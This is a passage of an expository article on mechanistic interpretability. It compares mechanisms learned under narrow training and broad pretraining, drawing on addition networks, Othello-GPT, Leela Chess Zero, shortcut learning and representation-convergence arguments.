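# Whether narrow-task training and broad pretraining select different kinds of mechanisms

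## The question and the tools for answering it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. A network can learn the same skill either by training on that skill alone or as a by-product of training on a huge and varied body of text. Researchers disagree about whether the breadth of the examples affects the kind of mechanism the network learns, meaning the series of internal steps that turns an input into an output.

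Addition has been studied in both narrowly and broadly trained networks. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small networks, most of them two or three layers deep, on sums, subtractions or both, and 29 of the 46 got fewer than ten questions wrong in a million. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, including Meta's Llama3-8B, that had learned to add while being trained to predict general text. The two kinds of network appear to add differently. Quirke and colleagues found an exact carrying procedure, while Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each cover part of the range of inputs. But the networks also differ in size (about 10 million weights against 8 billion for Llama3-8B) and in how they take in numbers (digit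 by digit in the small ones and as whole numbers in the large ones), so the comparison does not settle whether the breadth of training explains the difference.

### How training picks one mechanism among many

Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the procedure runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing in this loop specifies how the network should compute its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, not what they learn.

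Many different weight settings can reach the same low loss. Suppose that none of the sums in a training set need a carry. A network that adds each column separately would then fit the data perfectly, with the same loss as a network that carries correctly. Adding columns separately is a shortcut, a rule that works only because of an accident in the training data, and it fails on sums that need a carry. A lookup table of memorised answers would fit too, if the network had room for one. Quirke and colleagues rule out memorisation for their networks, since five-digit addition alone has 10 billion distinct questions and each training step drew fresh ones.

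The weights that training arrives at depend on the model's architecture, starting weights and data, the three things that define a single trained model in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025). Some of the resulting variation does not mean that the mechanisms differ. Trott compared nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Runs at the same size differed only in their random seed. Components that concentrate on the immediately preceding word appeared at about the same moment in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text, but their location varied. Two networks can therefore have the same mechanism in different places, so a comparison of mechanisms has to allow for differences in location.

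In this dispute, breadth refers to the training data. In narrow training, a network learns one task or one small family of inputs, usually starting from random weights, as the adding networks did. In broad pretraining, a network learns from a large and varied body of data, most often by predicting the next word of general text. The Pythia models, for example, were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. Nikankin and colleagues used models that had not been fine-tuned on arithmetic, to see what ordinary pretraining produces by itself.

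### Inside a transformer

The networks in both addition studies are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers or single digits) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, and both add their results to the vectors they receive. If $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, then, apart from a rescaling step,

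$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an experimenter can remove or replace one component's contribution and leave the others as they were. Most of the tools described below depend on this.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights to the available tokens and copies over a weighted mixture of what their vectors contain. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a much larger set of values, called neurons, passes these through a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Nikankin and colleagues report that when Llama3-8B completes "226 - 68 =", a few attention heads copy the numbers and the minus sign to the final position, where MLPs in the second half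 of the network then raise the score of the token "158".

### Instruments for finding a mechanism

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, which are the values its components compute on a given input. For example, Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe at each layer and position to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings.

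A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this difference using a probe that reads true or false from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They broke the activations down into thousands of separate features and removed some of them. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6% of the model's answers, while removing features that also strongly affected the model's output flipped between 13% and 27%, depending on how many were removed. Removing random features flipped 1%. On a held-out half of the data, the gap persisted but was smaller, with 8.5% of answers flipped for the probe-only features and 12.2% for those that also affected the output.

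Probes also need a baseline. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on properties of permutations (orderings of a list) and probed them for properties they had not learned. Probes on networks trained on one property explained 0.207 of the variance, compared with 0.215 for probes on an untrained network.

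**Activation patching** tests cause and effect in a model by copying activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component maps where the information travels.

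Copying from a run that produces the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ, for example when either of two components can do the job alone. Disrupting one then changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back.

The main weakness of patching is that a result covers only the prompts used, and only the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden, each asking which country the person leads, will miss any component that handles the fact that the answer is a country. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the result can also depend on how success is measured and how the prompt is altered. Patching results from sums below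 1,000 are therefore no evidence about how a model adds longer numbers.

In **ablation**, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then checks what the model gets worse at. Nikankin and colleagues zeroed the neurons belonging to one heuristic at a time, such as one that responds when the first number is even. Accuracy generally fell more on the arithmetic problems that the heuristic covers than on others.

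Networks often contain backups, so removing an important attention head can make it look far less important than it is. Another head may make up for part of the lost effect, about 70% of it in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. In the addition networks that Quirke and colleagues studied most closely, no single component was necessary for delivering the carry, although the answer depended on it.

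**Circuits.** A circuit is the subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find one by patching and then test it by ablating everything else. Nikankin and colleagues score the result by its faithfulness,

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)},$$

where $NL$ is the model's score for the right answer divided by its highest score for any answer. They compute it with only the circuit $c$ intact, with every component replaced by its average ($\emptyset$), and with the whole model $M$ intact. Their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B reached 0.96. That is unusually high, since Barez and colleagues put the typical figure for a circuit at 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

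A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the test replaces the components outside the circuit. Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 components they had mapped in a five-digit adding network. The circuit retained 0.94 of the network's accuracy when they replaced the rest with averages, but only 0.62 when they used activations from other inputs. A random set of 48 retained none of the accuracy in either test, so the components in the circuit clearly mattered. Finding a circuit also shows where a computation happens but not what kind it is, which limits its use for comparing narrow and broad training. An exact procedure and a bag of heuristics could both produce a faithful circuit, and Nikankin and colleagues could only decide between them by examining individual neurons.

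**CKA.** Centered kernel alignment compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. The experimenter runs both networks on $N$ inputs and collects the activations in two matrices, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean to get $\widetilde{X}$ and $\widetilde{Y}$, the linear version of the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert \widetilde{X}^{\top}\widetilde{Y} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \widetilde{X}^{\top}\widetilde{X} \rVert_F \, \lVert \widetilde{Y}^{\top}\widetilde{Y} \rVert_F},$$

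where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes, rotating one set of activations or scaling all of it by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. It is high when inputs that lie in similar directions in one network also do so in the other. Meng and colleagues, for instance, compared networks that had each learned a single property of permutations, and found a mean CKA of 0.14 for mathematically related properties and 0.09 for the rest.

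CKA scores shift easily. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features as causes. For example, if two networks each represent the same two unrelated properties with equal strength, their score is 1. If one network instead represents one of the properties three times as strongly, the score drops to 0.78, though both networks still contain the same information. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower the score, while *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the common way of estimating CKA can inflate it on small samples. Even an accurate score of 1 would describe only how the networks arrange the inputs. Patching and ablation are needed to test what later layers do with that arrangement.

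### The two positions

One side holds that broad pretraining removes shortcuts. A rule that exploits an accident in one task's data will usually fail on other tasks, whereas a generally useful component lowers the loss on many tasks at once. Since all the tasks share one set of weights, training should favour the reusable component. On this view, a narrowly trained network is a poor guide to a broadly trained one, because narrow training doesn't rule out shortcuts.

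The other side replies that training on a large and varied dataset favors any rule that improves predictions on some part of it. A model with billions of weights has room for many such rules, and it can reach low loss without merging them into a single procedure. Broader training data would then produce a larger collection of separate rules.

Much of the disagreement arises because the most detailed demonstrations of heuristics concern arithmetic and board games, but people extend them to language models in general. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that their finding could apply to other reasoning tasks, and they cite an analysis of a network trained on Othello moves that also relied on many heuristics. That network was narrowly trained, but so were the addition networks that learned an exact procedure, so narrow training alone does not predict which kind of mechanism appears. Newer evidence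 from a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, is also limited to addition. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that the model combines lookup tables with an estimate of the answer's size. Quirke and colleagues contrast this with the clean procedure in their own networks.

Trott argues that the field lacks clear principles for deciding when a mechanism found in one model should be expected in another. Meng and colleagues point out that the controlled studies have typically trained a network on a single task, so they have not examined the interactions between tasks that the argument from breadth depends on.

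## What makes two mechanisms different in kind

The argument from breadth conflates how general a mechanism is with how many tasks it serves. A mechanism can have either property without the other, but they are easy to confuse because a component that helps with many tasks seems likely to be general.

### Generality and sharing

Mechanisms differ in how general they are. Shortcuts, such as adding each column separately and never carrying, are the least general. A heuristic is a simple local rule that is right on part of the input range and contributes to the answer alongside other rules. Unlike a shortcut, a heuristic need not rest on an accident. Two even numbers always have an even sum, so a rule that favours even answers when both inputs are even is sound, though it can't determine which even number is right. An algorithm is one procedure that gives the right answer across the task's whole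 input range.

A mechanism is shared if it causally serves more than one task in the same network. A mechanism can be shared or not, and general or not, which gives four combinations. The table groups shortcuts with heuristics because neither covers the whole task.

| | Serves one task | Serves several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut or heuristic | A rule about four neighbouring squares in the board game Othello | "Two even numbers give an even answer", used for sums, differences and products |
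| Algorithm | The carrying procedure in a network trained only to add | One carrying procedure used for both addition and long multiplication |

The examples in the left column come from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered, while those in the right column are illustrations. The rule about even numbers weakens the argument from breadth. By that argument's logic, training on all three tasks would favour a neuron that implemented the rule, even though the rule is a heuristic. Pressure to share components therefore doesn't necessarily favour algorithms.

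A study can also show that two tasks share a representation without showing whether the procedure that computes it is general. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained small transformers on lists of moves from pairs of Othello-like games. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In one of the variants, the trapped discs disappear instead, and a different rule decides which moves are legal. For each game, they trained probes to read the contents of every square from the network's activations, then used the probes' weights to edit the board that the network represents. In the variant, edits made with the standard Othello probes changed the network's predictions almost as effectively as edits made with the variant's own probes, so the network uses a shared representation of the board for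 both games. It could still be computing that board by a general procedure or by many local rules.

### Three tests of kind

In the reversal test, the experimenter finds a regularity that held throughout training, gives the network inputs that break or reverse it, and checks whether the network still gets the right answer. For example, an adder trained on sums without carries would get sums with carries. A shortcut fails outright, a set of heuristics fails wherever rules that used to agree now conflict, and an algorithm keeps working. Because the test measures only behaviour, it can't distinguish an algorithm from a set of rules large enough to cover the new inputs.

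Most algorithms have intermediate variables, such as the carry in addition. The intervention test changes one of these variables inside the network and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm specifies. If the network adds by carrying, switching a carry from 0 to 1 should raise the next digit by one. Passing the test shows that the network uses the variable, but not how it computes the variable or whether something else can override it.

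The description test measures the length of the shortest accurate account of the mechanism. For a mechanism $M$ and a tolerated error $\varepsilon$, this is

$$K_\varepsilon(M) = \min\{\,|d| : d \text{ predicts what } M \text{ does with error at most } \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $|d|$ is the length of the description $d$. "What $M$ does" has to include its internal steps and its response to interventions. Otherwise the rulebook of Othello would count as a short description of any network that plays legally, however it managed to do so. Nobody can compute this minimum in practice, so researchers compare the best descriptions they have found. It helps to look at how the length grows with the task. A table of answers for adding two $n$-digit numbers needs $10^{2n}$ entries, while the instructions for carrying stay the same length for any $n$.

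These tests can give conflicting results for the same network, as two well-studied game-playing models show. Both models trained on a single game.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Li's team chose Othello because its rules are simple but it has far too many possible games to memorise. The network has eight layers and about 25 million weights. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules, and the games in its main training set were sequences of random legal moves. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* reports that 0.01% of its predictions were illegal, compared with 93.29% before training. When Li's team withheld a quarter of the possible games from training, the rate was only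 0.02%.

Li's team then trained probes to read the colour of every square from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, succeeded, while linear probes did badly. But a nonlinear probe might itself be computing the board instead of finding it in the network, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. They used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% in the best layer. Linear probes on a randomised network reached about 35%.

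The same probes gave Nanda and colleagues a simple way to run the intervention test. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They tried this on 1,000 positions and counted the errors in the network's predictions, judged by which moves would be legal on the edited board. Without the edit the network made an average of 2.72 errors, and with it 0.10. Li's team had already found that such edits work even for boards that no legal game could produce. Othello-GPT therefore passes the intervention test for the board as a whole.

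Later work has strengthened this result. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) erased the directions their probes used and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes did no better than chance, so the network doesn't seem to keep a second linear copy of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the board layout.

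However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the network had often identified every legal move before the layer where it had the full board right. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves once few squares are empty. For instance, an empty square surrounded by enemy discs is very likely to be a legal move.

#### Many local rules

The intervention test doesn't show how Othello-GPT works out the board. A 2024 analysis, which Singh and colleagues later extended, found many local rules. One case study from that project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one of them. If a player has just moved on A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is blank, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is a heuristic because it sometimes fires when it gives the wrong colour, and later layers then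 have to correct the error.

The 2024 team found similar rules for deciding which moves are legal. A move is legal if it traps at least one line of enemy discs, and an 8×8 board has 1,036 possible such lines. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each promote a single move identified 75.2% of these lines almost perfectly. Including all neurons and loosening the threshold raised this to 90.6%. The team's best guess was that the network had learned many independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

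Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules by fitting each neuron with a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees fitted fewer than half of the neurons in layer 5 well (913 of 2,048). When the researchers replaced those neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. They also switched off the neurons tied to one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, and measured the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal. Away from the centre of the board, that probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where the pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern did. The rules are therefore causal, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability above that threshold.

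*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Jim Maar's 2025 account of his bachelor's thesis, is less favourable to the heuristics reading. Maar identified neurons that seemed to follow rules for flipping discs. For each move, he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the others with their averages. If the rules were the mechanism, the network should still have flipped the right discs, but in most layers it did no better than when he replaced every neuron. Maar calls this "mild evidence against" the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, and he warns that he tested only one set of rules and may have had a bug in his code.

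He had more success with the attention heads. Many of them copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving most weight to the moves that flipped it. This simplified account matched the colours written by the real attention layers about 82% of the time. It is also much shorter than a list of rules, because the same description applies to every square.

#### Heuristics or a parallel algorithm

One reply to the heuristics reading is that rules that are usually right, followed by corrections, may be close to the best a transformer of this shape can do. The obvious algorithm for tracking a board updates it move by move, with each update depending on the last, which takes up to 60 steps in a full game. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and as Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer can't feed its finished output back in as a new input. When a layer finishes working out the board at move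 20, the same layer at move 21 can't use the result, so the layers have to work with boards that are still partly wrong.

The reply also bears on what counts as one algorithm. A program for finding legal moves might consist of a few nested loops: for every empty square and every direction, check for a line of enemy discs that ends in one of the player's own. Someone who watched the processor run without seeing the source code would record a long series of local checks. If the checks ran in parallel, as they would in a transformer, even their order wouldn't reveal the loops. Circuit theorists face the same problem. Simple logic gates can add two numbers in a fixed number of layers, and each gate looks like a local rule. Because a circuit accepts inputs of only one size, theorists look for a short program that generates the right circuit for every size.

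The 1,036 patterns in Othello show how much this choice matters for the description test. On a board $n$ squares wide, the number of patterns is

$$2n(n-1)(n-2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(n-1)(n-2)(2n-3),$$

where the first term counts rows and columns and the second counts diagonals. Doubling the width of the board to 16 raises the total to 10,780. A list with one rule per pattern would grow tenfold, while the loop that generates the list would stay the same length. Described neuron by neuron, a network that covered every pattern would look like a bag of heuristics. At the level of the loop, the same network would be running an algorithm.

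However, the loop is an accurate description only if the network covers the patterns evenly, and the evidence suggests that Othello-GPT doesn't quite do so. The 2024 analysis found clear detectors for most patterns but not all. The network also makes an illegal prediction about once in 10,000 moves, which a correct loop would never do. Allowing a small error $\varepsilon$ would make the loop a fair summary of how the network picks legal moves, but nobody has yet found a short, accurate description of how it computes the board.

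### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program to find out whether it relies on heuristics about the current position or represents future moves internally. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each square of the board as a token, so an experimenter can patch the activations of one square at a time.

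The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that each had a single winning first move. They discarded puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since heuristics might be enough for those, and puzzles that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. For each remaining puzzle, they made a corrupted position with one small change, such as an extra piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's, so that patching would pick up whatever Leela does beyond simple heuristics.

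The experiments looked for traces of the third move in the winning line, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply:

- **Patching.** In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged only 0.55.
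- **Ablation.** One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this single attention weight to zero cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights all at once had a much smaller effect.
- **Probing.** A simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

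Jenner and colleagues conclude that Leela uses look-ahead in certain positions. They deliberately filtered for positions that call for it, and they don't claim that Leela uses it everywhere. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle and don't explain step by step how Leela finds the future moves.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, filled some of these gaps. He found traces of the fifth move and weaker ones of the seventh. In positions with two roughly equal options, disrupting the later move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, so it appears to represent both lines. The attention head in layer 12 responds when the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to. It seems to respond the same way wherever this pattern comes in the sequence, as a general procedure would. But the head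 matters much more when the line ends in checkmate, and a different head is more active in other positions. Cruz says he can't determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

The sharpest disagreement between the tests comes from Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but was later overtaken. Using the same kind of filter as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. All the traces of look-ahead were still present in them. The single attention weight in layer 12 still mattered, and probes still found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

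The network's preference for safe moves grew stronger in the last layers. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move began a line with a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace it with a quieter move. To test whether this preference explained the failures, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations. When they made it give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering made it fail some other puzzles, but the share it solved in a general set of 10,000 still rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

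Leela's network probably makes this mistake because safe moves are usually good in its training games, so it learned to favour them even in rare positions where they are wrong. The training target doesn't explain the mistake. The network learns to predict which moves the engine's search will favour, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of the weight.

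In these positions, Leela passes the intervention test for look-ahead but fails the reversal test. Both results are correct, because the network contains something that behaves like an algorithm for finding the move and a heuristic that can override it. A single label for the whole network would leave out one of them.

### Why narrow training doesn't settle the kind of mechanism

Narrow training produced an exact carrying procedure in the addition networks and, it seems, mostly local rules in Othello-GPT. In the chess network Leela, it produced look-ahead that a preference for safe moves can override.

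Other features of the three cases might explain more. Othello-GPT has to compress up to 60 dependent steps into eight layers, whereas Leela receives the current board as its input. Leela also learns from the results of a search, so its training target already reflects looking ahead, while Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves. Because the networks differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

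The Othello results are also a reason to be cautious about the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues report in broadly trained language models. Many neurons that each follow a local rule could be implementing either a bag of heuristics or an algorithm that runs in parallel. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to check whether a short description generates the rules, whether the rules cover the whole input range, and whether the network's errors occur on inputs the rules don't cover.

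## The argument that many tasks force shared solutions

The networks that play Othello and chess each learned a single task, so they can't show what happens when one network has to learn many. The argument that breadth favours shared, general computation has four premises:

1. Many different mechanisms solve a narrow task equally well.
2. Training tends to find the cheapest of them.
3. Fewer mechanisms can serve many tasks at once.
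4. Storing a step that several tasks have in common costs less than storing a separate copy for each task.

The claims about narrow tasks have good experimental support, but the claims about many tasks are harder to test. The latter are appealing partly because of an assumption that is easy to miss.

### Narrow tasks and cheap solutions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020), a review of the early evidence, describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes swapped corners, it misclassified them, because it had learned to classify by location. Shape and location both predicted the training labels perfectly, so the loss did not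 favour shape over location.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), by Harshay Shah and colleagues, introduced a sharper test. Each input joins a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck, so a network could classify the inputs using either image alone. Every network the team trained reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and changing the photograph made no difference to its answers. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so they weren't too hard to learn.

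Those figures could also mean that the networks preferred the digits because they were more reliable. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) varied how well the digits predicted the class and found that networks gave them priority regardless. The networks used the photographs only where the digits weren't informative enough. When the inputs also contained a simple patch, the networks used the patch first, then the digit, then the photograph.

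*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) showed how to make a network use the photographs without changing the data. Yunis trained a small network on the same paired images, found the three strongest directions in each of its weight matrices, and then trained a new network that could not use those directions. He repeated this for many rounds, blocking more directions each time. In the first round, swapping the digits between classes raised the error rate to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs had no effect. In the late rounds, swapping the photographs produced error rates above 60%.

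The training error came close to zero in every round, so the same small network could fit the same data in several ways. Ordinary training consistently found the one that used the digits. However, the technique barely helped on a larger image task. Groups of networks trained this way reached 30.4% accuracy on unfamiliar data, compared with 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that the larger networks rebuilt the same features along directions he hadn't blocked.

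#### What makes a mechanism cheap

A rule that is cheap for a small dataset may be expensive for a large one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise by treating a trained network as a compressed description of its training labels. The cost of using a rule $p$ on $N$ examples is

$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions, compared with the best possible rule. If training minimises this total, the favoured rule depends on $N$.

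Suppose that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.1 bits per example, while a more reliable rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.01. The shortcut uses fewer total bits up to 10,000 examples, and the reliable rule uses fewer after that. A third rule takes 5,000 bits and wastes nothing because it also exploits quirks of the sources the data came from. It uses the fewest total bits beyond 400,000 examples but, unlike the reliable rule, may fail on data from a new source.

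Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. Each digit's colour was correlated with the right answer, and each image carried a watermark that helped only a network that had memorised many arbitrary patterns. With little data, the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. In a second set of experiments, they relied on shape at first but switched to the watermarks once there was enough data to make memorising them worthwhile. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

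These results partly support the case for breadth. Marty and colleagues expect varied sources to make a model abandon a shortcut sooner, because a rule that depends on one source's quirks predicts badly on the others. But their theory also implies that a large enough dataset makes complicated, unreliable rules worth learning, so more data need not lead to more general mechanisms.

Marty and colleagues estimate $L(p)$ from how much data a network needs before it predicts well, so a "cheap" rule here is one that a network learns from little data. Such a rule might still take thousands of neurons to implement, and a neuron-by-neuron description of it could be very long.

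#### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can make accurate predictions across a whole task without using the physical law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The formula they found looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, in which force falls with the square of the distance, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned heuristics specific to its original task.

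A planet on a stable orbit follows an ellipse, and a few earlier positions are enough to work out the ellipse and the planet's speed along it. A network could therefore predict the next position correctly without representing force. The training data covered many solar systems, but every example posed the same problem, so the variety created no pressure to learn anything that would help with a different one.

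The study relies on fine-tuning, which shows what a network extends easily to a new task. A network could contain something close to Newton's law that a short round of fine-tuning fails to bring out. But if the network had been applying a single law, the formulas shouldn't have changed from one sample to the next.

### Counting the solutions

The claim that fewer mechanisms can serve many tasks than can serve a few is best known from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which calls it the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that fewer representations (a network's ways of turning inputs into vectors) work for $N$ tasks than for any smaller number $M$, so training on more tasks should leave fewer possible solutions. Huh and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, whose contravariance principle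 holds that harder goals have fewer solutions.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate representations and each task accepts a tenth of them, independently of the other tasks. One task leaves 100 candidates. A second task accepts about a tenth of those, which leaves 10, and a third leaves one. If $S_i$ is the set of representations that solve task $i$, then

$$|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N| \le |S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_M| \quad \text{for } M < N.$$

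This is true of any sets, because adding a requirement can never let in a candidate that failed the earlier ones.

The intersection gives the right count only if one representation has to solve every task. If the network has room for two representations and can use a different one for each task, it can combine any of the 100 solutions to the first task with any of the 100 solutions to the second. That makes 10,000 joint solutions, and only 10 of them use the same representation for both tasks.

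A weaker form of the hypothesis still holds, in which adding a task narrows the options but does not favour sharing. A network with two slots has a million possible settings, of which 100,000 solve the first task and 10,000 solve both. Both slots have the same representation in 1,000 of the million settings, 100 of the 100,000 that solve the first task, and 10 of the 10,000 that solve both, so the proportion stays at one in a thousand.

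A shared representation is only slightly more likely when the tasks are related. Even if the same 100 representations worked for both tasks, only 100 of the 10,000 joint solutions would use one representation for both. Counting solutions therefore can't show that breadth leads to shared computation. Something has to prevent the network from solving its tasks separately, or at least penalize separate solutions.

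A small network trained on many tasks may have to share solutions between them because it has no room for separate ones. But the models at issue are large, and Huh and colleagues argue that larger models are more likely to converge on a shared representation because they are more likely to be able to express the best one. They recognise that a large model could also learn a needlessly complicated solution, but argue that networks are biased towards simple ones and that this bias is stronger in larger models.

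The same bias made Shah's networks ignore the photographs. It favours sharing only if the shared solution is the simplest way to do all the tasks together, which the premise about storage is meant to establish. Huh and colleagues don't extend their argument to specialised systems. They write that "for any special purpose there may be shortcuts", and that these may be more efficient than a representation of reality.

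The choice of tasks matters as well as the number. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) uses a theorem to argue that networks converge when their tasks collectively span the underlying structure of the data. A hundred tasks that depend only on an object's colour would not require a network to represent the object's shape.

### Whether large models converge

If many tasks leave few solutions, large models trained separately should come to represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a set of test tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image they found the 10 most similar images according to the vision model, and for its caption the 10 most similar captions according to the language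 model. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\mathcal{N}^{A}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{B}_k(i)\right|,$$

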